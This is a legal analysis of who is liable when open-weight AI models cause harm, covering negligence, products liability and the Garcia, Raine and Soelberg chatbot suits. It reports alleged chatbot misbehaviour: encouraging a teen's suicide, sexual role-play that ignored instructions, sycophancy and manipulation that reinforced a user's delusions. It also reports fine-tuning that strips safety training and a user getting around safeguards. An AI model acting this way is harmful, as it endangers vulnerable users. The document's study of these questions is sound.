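# Liability for harm from open-weight AI models: developers, fine-tuners, local software makers and users

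## How open-weight models reach users, and the liability rules that apply

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and run the model on their own computer. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. With ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text in and get text back.

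Hosted and downloaded models can both give dangerous medical advice, encourage a suicidal teenager or help a thief write malware. A person injured by a hosted chatbot knows which company to sue, but someone hurt by a downloaded model has to work out who must pay among several companies and individuals, most of whom have never dealt with one another. In the United States, the answer depends mainly on tort law, under which people claim damages for wrongful injury. This law is largely made by judges and differs from state to state, and courts have only begun to apply it to general-purpose AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists the first major batch of suits. Most are against Character Technologies and OpenAI over chatbots that those companies host, so lawyers have to reason by analogy about local models.

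### From the training run to the laptop

Before a developer uploads an open-weight model, it controls nearly everything that matters: the training data, the safety tests, the training to refuse certain requests, the documentation, the licence, and whether to publish at all. After the upload, it controls very little. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer who later discovers a flaw in published weights can neither monitor the model's behaviour nor correct it. The developer can post a better version, but nobody has to install it. Its licence may forbid harmful uses, but that does little to restrain people the developer can't see. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

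A hobbyist may then download the weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on new examples, perhaps to get better fiction or a more affectionate companion. The result is either a complete altered model or an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The fine-tuner chooses the new data and decides how much to test the result, and the original developer may never hear of it. With modest skill and little money, a fine-tuner can deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuners can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes that standard evaluations often failed to detect. Accidental weakening is the more awkward case for liability, since nobody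 meant any harm and perhaps nobody noticed the problem.

Then someone, often a third party, compresses the file, usually by quantization, which means rounding each weight to fewer digits. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of AI that runs on personal hardware, describes reductions from 32 or 16 bits per weight to as few as 3. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with eight billion weights from 16 gigabytes to 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Rounding can reduce quality somewhat, but the company Unsloth shrank DeepSeek-R1, a model built for several data-centre servers, enough to run on high-end consumer machines.

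The compressed file goes to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models other people upload. Hugging Face is the main one, and by July 2025 it held more than 200,000 text-generation models. A hub can see downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) drew on Hugging Face's whole download history, which begins in June 2020, but relied on a hand-collected record of which models descend from which. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) adds that a hub decides what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on the files and what access restrictions to enforce. A hub can also take a model down, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded or see how they are used.

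To use the file, a person needs a local runner such as Ollama, llama.cpp or LM Studio. This program loads the weights into memory, feeds them the user's text and computes the reply. With Ollama, one command downloads a model and starts it. The maker of a runner picks the default settings and, in Ollama's case, the catalogue of models. In the company announcement *all aboard open models* (2026), Ollama's founders promise that a customer's data never has to leave the machine when models run locally. If so, Ollama cannot inspect those conversations or notice when one turns dangerous. But Ollama also rents out its own servers. Its catalogue page *Cloud models* offers 17 of 245 models that way, including Mistral Large 4, which has roughly a trillion weights, too many for an ordinary laptop. Anyone who picks one of these models is using a service hosted by Ollama.

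The user comes last and can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), change the settings, add an adapter or connect the model to tools. In Buytaert's example, a model can write a database command, but the command runs only if someone has given the surrounding software permission to run it. On a private machine, the user often gives that permission. When a business builds the model into a product and offers it to others, the business, known as the deployer, gives it. Any log of a purely local conversation is stored on the machine where it took place, and the machine's owner can erase it.

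With a hosted chatbot, one company does nearly all of these jobs. OpenAI trains the model, keeps the weights, writes the system prompt and runs the servers. Ramakrishnan lists what this allows the company to do: monitor for suspicious queries with software and human reviewers, check ages and identities, retrain the model when a flaw appears, suspend accounts, and steer distressed users toward mental-health help. A host that lets outside companies fine-tune its model can still watch how they do it and cut them off. Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect", and the plaintiffs now suing would criticize them more harshly, but hosted chatbots do have them, along with logs.

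### How capable open models are, and who uses them

The best open-weight models run a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American one. The research group Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months. The gap is somewhat larger in cybersecurity, where misuse could harm many people at once. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,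 analysis finds* (2026).

These scores overstate what a laptop can do, because the leading open models are too big to run on one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone at home is running a clearly weaker model than Kimi. But a model doesn't need frontier capability to deepen a vulnerable person's delusion. Most of the chatbot suits on Ramakrishnan's list date from 2025, so they concern models that the open leaders have long since overtaken.

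Use of open-weight models is harder to measure than their capability. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that people had downloaded Qwen models almost a billion times by March 2026, but small models dominate download counts, and downloads don't show how many people use a model. Ollama claims 8.9 million developers. In a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Scientists use open-weight models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, 44 percent relied on an open-weight one. Mozilla also reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever host the customer picks, had open weights. All of that traffic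 went to hosted models, so it shows that open-weight models are popular but not how much people run them on their own computers. Nobody seems to have a count of private conversations with local models, and it's hard to see how anyone would get one, because a model running offline sends no usage data. Sokhansanj gives much the same reason for the thin evidence on how people misuse local models.

### Negligence

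Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, is the tort that most plainly covers everyone in this chain. A claimant must prove a duty, a breach of it, factual cause, a foreseeable connection between the breach and the harm, and damage of a kind the law compensates. For example, in one of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a teenager downloads an open model and harms himself after talking with it, and the developer had never adequately tested whether the model tends to encourage self-harm.

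Duty is usually easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't require a contract, so it doesn't matter that the developer and the teenager never dealt with each other. Judges sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds. Courts have ruled, for example, that a car dealer has no duty to find out whether a customer holds a driving licence, and a developer or hub would no doubt want a similar exception.

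Breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's place. Jurors can consider industry practice. If other developers routinely test for self-harm conversations and the defendant didn't, that counts heavily against it. Breaking a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of injury would also count heavily.

Many claimants will struggle to prove factual cause. They must show that the developer's *carelessness*, not just the model, caused the injury. This means showing that with proper testing the developer would have held the model back or fixed it, and the teenager would not have been harmed. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this link may be difficult to prove because nobody can trace what goes on inside these models, and that developers should therefore be liable without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have met such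 difficulties before and eased the claimant's burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

That answers Weil reasonably well for a hosted chatbot. Open weights raise the more basic problem, which Ramakrishnan also recognizes, that victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A hosted service can keep records that would show this, but a developer has no such records for a model run from a downloaded file, so a company worried about lawsuits has a perverse reason to prefer the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan says negligence rules counter this incentive, because choosing the riskier release without adequate reason can itself count as carelessness. That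 is true, but only a victim who can already identify the model can make that argument.

The requirement of a foreseeable connection protects defendants from liability for remote or freak consequences. In AI cases, it will matter mainly when other people misuse a model. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's wrongdoing was unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies would struggle to claim surprise after publicly warning of misuse themselves. Foreseeability is a flexible concept, though, and some courts have shielded gun makers even from misuse that anyone could have predicted. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI much as they have over guns.

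Finally, damage usually means physical injury or harm to property. The duty of care is much narrower for purely financial or emotional loss. In Ramakrishnan's example, a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and under existing negligence doctrine neither the developer nor anyone else would owe anything.

### Defective products

Products liability is a separate set of rules that makes commercial sellers and distributors of a defective product, including shops and wholesalers, liable for the injuries it causes. There are three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when an individual item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked. A corrupted copy of a weights file might be the nearest equivalent. A product has a design defect when the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, even if every copy was made as intended. It has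 a warning defect when the seller failed to give adequate instructions or warn of foreseeable risks.

Courts use two tests for design defects, which matter most for AI, and states differ over which to apply. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its advantages. California's standard jury instruction for the second test requires the claimant to prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

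Only part of product liability is strict, meaning that it doesn't require proof of carelessness, though people often describe all of it that way. Ramakrishnan observes that the risk-benefit test and the rules on warnings come quite close to negligence, while the rules on manufacturing defects and the consumer expectations test are stricter.

It is unsettled whether product liability law applies to AI. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that, under the most common view, software was not covered unless it came inside a physical product. Since then, a Missouri appeals court has treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product, and a federal trial court in Florida has done the same for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Applying the law to open-weight models is harder still, because it covers only commercial distribution and many developers give their models away.

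Ramakrishnan also doubts that products liability suits model weights, because an automated search finds them during training and no engineer designs them directly. If a model turns out to have a harmful hidden tendency, the real complaint is usually that the developer tested too little, and a jury told to imagine an "alternative design" may overlook this. Catherine Sharkey, probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, answers that a claimant can use the developer's choices about data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan agrees but still thinks that treating the model as a product will sometimes distort how jurors weigh those choices. On either view, the practical advice for the teenager's family is to plead both negligence and products liability.

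### Dangerous activities and immunity

A stronger form of strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Anyone who does these things is liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Courts decide what belongs on the list by considering the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Releasing a very powerful model could conceivably qualify. But judges are reluctant to add to the list, and they typically decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession, which seems clearly true of published weights.

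Intermediary immunity protects those who carry or host other people's content from liability for it. The main American version is Section 230, a statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hub that hosts other people's models would benefit from this immunity, but whether a model or its output counts as someone else's information is contested.

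### Control, and who can pay

Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing project Drupal, proposes that responsibility should follow control. Model developers would answer for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for the provenance and integrity of files, product builders for the permissions they grant, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal's programmers aren't to blame when somebody runs a fraudulent website on their code, but they should answer for how they handle a reported security hole, because they control that. The principle is appealing because it assigns responsibility to those who could still have prevented the harm. It also fits with negligence, since people can only be careless where they have a choice.

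The principle need not let developers off lightly, even though Buytaert describes himself as "firmly in the open-weights camp". Releasing a model's weights is an irreversible choice, and Buytaert accepts that with a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

The main difficulty with liability for local models is collecting damages. The person with the most control at the moment of harm is often the user, who may be untraceable, penniless or the victim. Before that, it may have been a fine-tuner known only by a username. A person may never learn that a thief used AI to steal their bank login, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and even a successful claimant can collect no more than the defendant has. The parties with money, such as a large developer or a well-funded maker of software for running models locally, have the least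 control by the time harm occurs. Buytaert thinks it is easier to decide who should answer for harm afterwards than to decide what governments should require beforehand, but this seems doubtful for local models.

American courts have always considered more than control when assigning liability. When Californian judges decide whether to extend strict products liability to a defendant in the chain of distribution, they consider whether the defendant could have pressed the manufacturer for a safer product, whether it can spread the cost, and whether it may be the only member of the chain whom the injured person can reasonably reach. Ramakrishnan applies these factors to a hobbyist who downloads a defective open model and puts it online in a small app. The first two weigh against holding the hobbyist liable. The third might weigh in favour of liability if the original developer is out of reach.

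## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot treated as a product

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia of Orlando sued the makers of the chatbot app Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI was a hosted service, so nobody in the case had downloaded a model. The judge had to decide whether such software is a product, and whether Google could be liable for technology inside another company's app. But both questions also arise when someone builds an app on open weights.

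### What Garcia alleged

On Character.AI, people talk to "characters", chatbots that play celebrities, fictional figures, tutors or therapists. Users can create a character by typing a name, a greeting and a description, and the company's language model generates the character's replies. By Garcia's account, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with a character, and died by suicide.

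Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet. The founders had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and started Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

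The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) described Google as a "co-creator" of the app. Garcia's lawyers claimed strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, along with negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. They also claimed negligence per se, which is negligence shown by the breach of a safety statute, here one that protects minors from sexual conduct online. They argued that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost.

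The lawyers argued that Character.AI was a product because the company mass-marketed it, app stores distributed identical copies, and it had "a definite appearance and location" on a device once installed. These points apply better to a downloaded model than to Character.AI. Everyone who downloads the same Qwen file gets an identical copy, and the whole model is stored on the owner's disk. Sewell's phone held only the app, while the model ran on servers.

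Another part of the argument is hard to apply to open-weight models. Garcia's lawyers stressed that Character Technologies kept control of every character, whoever had created it. Creators couldn't read other people's conversations with their characters, and the model sometimes ignored their instructions, so that a character told not to behave sexually did so anyway. A user running a model on a private computer can rewrite the instructions or swap the model, so the same reasoning would weigh against holding the developer liable.

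The complaint also says that by autumn 2024, Character Technologies had stopped training its own models from scratch and was building on open ones such as Meta's Llama. Sewell had died months earlier, so this hardly mattered to Garcia's case, and she did not sue Meta. If he had started using the app eighteen months later, her lawyers would have had to consider doing so.

### A product in its design, but not in its ideas

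In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss the case (*Order*, 2025). On such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Florida law didn't define "product". The state follows an older edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which gives examples (a car, a water heater, a chair) but no definition. The newer edition defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and adds that other things count if their distribution and use are similar enough.

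Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Conway cited a suit by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and another over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Both failed for this reason. *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) went the other way. The plaintiff was hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the plaintiff's claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

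Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and a character's remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and saying "uhm". She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from design defects, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Words may have harmed Sewell, but Conway considered the harmful conversations "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

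That works well for the missing age check, which might have kept Sewell out regardless of what the characters would have said to him. It works less well for the human mannerisms, because a character's "uhm" is both a design choice and a word in a conversation. Since a developer shapes nearly all of a language model's output through training, a good lawyer can redescribe almost any harmful reply as a design defect. Conway didn't have to decide how far that argument extends, though a trial would probably have forced her to.

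Conway's distinction also affects whom to sue over a model run at home. Age checks, reporting tools and content controls are features of an app, so a plaintiff who complains that they were missing should sue whoever built the software around the model. Only the humanlike manner could plausibly come from the weights, and a system prompt can produce that too. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers said that Conway had reached the core issue of whether the language model itself is a defective product, but her wording is narrower and calls the app a product.

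Other courts have disagreed about similar software. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, though it did not consider whether the recommendation algorithms might be products. The same year, a federal court in California handling many suits over social media addiction compared particular functions of the platforms to tangible goods and let product claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, presents *Garcia* as an extension of that approach to standalone AI systems. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* gives a similar impression. There does seem to be a trend, but the software decisions Conway discussed all came from trial courts. One of them, about the dating app Grindr, was only a magistrate judge's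 recommendation, and it was never adopted because the parties settled.

### The claims that did not depend on a product

Garcia's negligence claim could have survived even if the app had been a service. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because the law doesn't ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a special relationship, which usually requires physical custody, as when a hospital admits a patient. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. On the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI to the public met both conditions.

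An open-weight developer would rely on that proviso because its control ends once it uploads the model. A claimant would answer that releasing the model was itself careless. Conway had no reason to choose between these positions, because Character Technologies could change its app at any time.

Conway dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, without leave to amend. The claim requires outrageous conduct, which she noted typically means offensive physical contact in Florida, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through a screen. Any such conduct was also directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who wasn't present and didn't know about it. Conway also dismissed Alphabet, at Garcia's request, and required the founders to wait 90 days before again contesting the court's jurisdiction over them as non-residents of Florida.

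Some of the surviving claims were stronger than others. The negligence per se claim depended on whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity under Florida law, and Conway allowed it to proceed because both sides had offered only conclusory statements about that question. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway knew of no rule requiring her to plead a history of heeding warnings.

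### The free-speech defence

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. Conway accepted the first part of this argument, that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. A company can't usually rely on other people's rights, but Conway compared the case to one in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to.

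The company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, and the First Amendment protects both games and social media. Conway asked how the characters were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, but the defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

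Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and her heading for the passage adds "at this stage". She was declining to end the case on this ground before anyone had gathered evidence. A critical commentary from the American Enterprise Institute accepts that she could still have decided the question later. Many people took her decision as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes this mistake and also leaves out the limits on the product ruling.

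*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. That seems harsh for about eight pages, but they don't give a test that another judge could apply. The ruling doesn't prevent open-weight developers from raising the same defence, and they may one day argue it more strongly, since posting a file for anyone to read and alter looks more like publishing than running a companion app does.

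### Google as component supplier

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers answered that Google had supplied a component, a part that another company builds into its own product. Conway applied a rule that Florida courts take from the newer Restatement, under which a component supplier can be liable in two situations. The first is when a defect in the component itself caused the harm, as when a company sells a cracked brake disc to a carmaker. The second is when the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. An example is a company that sells a sound engine but helps a boatbuilder fit it where it will overheat.

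Conway first reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. She cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), where the makers of a brand-name drug had not supplied a component to a generic manufacturer that merely copied their label.

But Garcia also alleged that the model beneath Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She said Google had also provided the specialised chips without which Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this considerable involvement, if true, could amount to substantial participation. She contrasted it with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn, and the court still found no substantial participation.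 Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike character, which had led Sewell to read too much into its words.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, so Conway found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She distinguished Google's alleged assistance from that in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS. Those companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

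A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Matt Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, called the component ruling historic.

### A stranger's app built on open weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model for free, and someone the developer has never heard of uses it to build a companion app with a seductive persona and no age check. A teenager then comes to harm.

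An aiding-and-abetting claim looks hopeless here because the developer doesn't know what the stranger is doing and offered the file to everyone on the same terms, much as Twitter offered its service in *Taamneh*. That might change if the developer learned of the app and then gave its maker special help.

The component claim is harder to dismiss. The developer's lawyers would certainly quote Conway's remark about technology that Google had made public. But that technology was probably published research. The original complaint footnotes two scientific papers on the design of language models when it describes Shazeer's work at Google. Someone who reads a paper still has to build and train a model, just as the generic drug company in *Levine* had to make its own drug, whereas someone who downloads weights installs what the developer made. Conway's remark therefore gives good protection to people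 who publish methods, but much weaker protection to people who publish models. It is also brief, and she doesn't seem to have had open weights in mind.

If the weights do count as a component, the teenager's family could argue that they were defective on the day of release. The family would also have to show that giving a model away is commercial distribution, which is disputed. Evidence that the unaltered model tends to encourage self-harm in long conversations would help them greatly. If the danger came from the stranger's persona, or from fine-tuning that removed the safeguards, the developer could argue that the component it supplied was sound. Many cases would fall between these two. A model that will play any role is useful to a novelist but dangerous in an app for lonely teenagers, and it isn't obvious that such a model is defective as a component.

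The family would have a weaker argument that the developer took part in the integration. Designing seats alongside Saturn's engineers wasn't enough, and uploading a file with some documentation and sample code involves far less. A developer would come closer to Google's alleged position if it sent staff to help, fine-tuned the model for that particular app or supplied the servers.

Under the integration rule, a developer that works closely with an app maker to add safety filters takes on more legal risk than one that uploads its weights and has no further involvement. The component rule on its own therefore discourages developers from working with app makers, though negligence law can partly correct for that, as Ramakrishnan argues it does for risky releases.

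### The settlements and the weight of the ruling

The lawsuit went on for less than eight months after Conway's ruling. The docket summary in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that one founder tried again to leave the case in August 2025, arguing that he had never done business in Florida. Garcia was still opposing him in December. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants settled four other cases as well. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

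According to court filings traced in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Garcia's settlement became final only on 15 October 2026, when she dismissed her claims with prejudice, which means she can't bring them again. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also ended their suits that month. The New York plaintiff's filing refers to a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The terms of Garcia's deal do not appear on the docket, so outsiders can't tell whether Google paid anything, or how much.

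By then Character Technologies had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in 2023 (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). A family suing it today would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors, so Garcia's lawyers had good reason to work so hard to keep Google in the case.

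*Garcia* is a useful but limited precedent. No jury decided that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and a settlement proves neither. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, partly because defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal when they lose a motion to dismiss. Her decision binds no other judge, and Florida's courts are free to disagree with her because product liability is a matter of state law. Still, plaintiffs can cite a published and fairly careful opinion to get past the objection that software is never a product. Getting past it allows a plaintiff to demand internal documents and puts pressure on the defendant to settle.

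As of late October 2026, Moen had found no court that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, but plaintiffs continue to file new suits. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies and its founders the day after the January settlement notice, and other families have sued OpenAI. Law360 reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that a North Carolina couple brought a product liability claim against Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop.

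## The ChatGPT suicide and delusion lawsuits: defect, causation and the user's own conduct

Garcia settled before a jury decided whether a chatbot caused her son's death. The families now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT may have to prove causation at trial. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that spring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI.

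### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam started out using ChatGPT for homework. According to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025), his parents allege that over several months it came to encourage his suicide and gave him instructions. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's case tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists claims of strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

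The design claims concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the Raines and seven later plaintiffs object to features including a memory that accumulates intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to prolong conversations, and sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them). For strict liability, the Raines must show that the design was defective under one of California's two tests and that the defect harmed Adam. They also claim that OpenAI failed to warn Adam or his parents of a danger it knew or should have known about.

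The negligence claims cover much of the same ground but focus on OpenAI's conduct. The family's lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In an amended complaint, the Raines also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its instructions for how its models handle talk of suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025.

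It helps to plead negligence as well as product liability. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims against several social media companies but let a negligence claim go ahead.

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, relying on his full chat history. Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and by OpenAI's count ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing). OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from asking for help to harm themselves or getting around the safeguards.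 It said his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California state courts on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

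Their lawyers then asked for a single judge to manage these cases and the Raines' together, in what California calls a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (No. 5431). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, presumably because their case was the oldest and they didn't want to wait for the others. Four more cases had arrived by 3 February 2026, when Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for all twelve. He also stayed them until a permanent judge took over, and nobody could challenge the pleadings during the stay.

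Coordination means the parties don't have to argue the same legal points and question the same OpenAI employees twelve times. The claims remain separate, so each plaintiff must still prove what caused the injury in their own case.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that question or any other challenge to the pleadings, or to have set a trial date.

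### One family, two lawsuits

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank, acting for Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in state court that December (Fortune (2025)). That case is one of the coordinated twelve. Later that month, Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

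OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case was over. Federal courts may defer to a state case in this way only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, because the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, while the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about one of these risks than the other.

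Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether it caused either death, or even whether Lyons had stated a valid claim, so news that the suit could "proceed" made the ruling sound more important than it was. As of December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on those questions in the case or set a trial date.

### The state attorneys general

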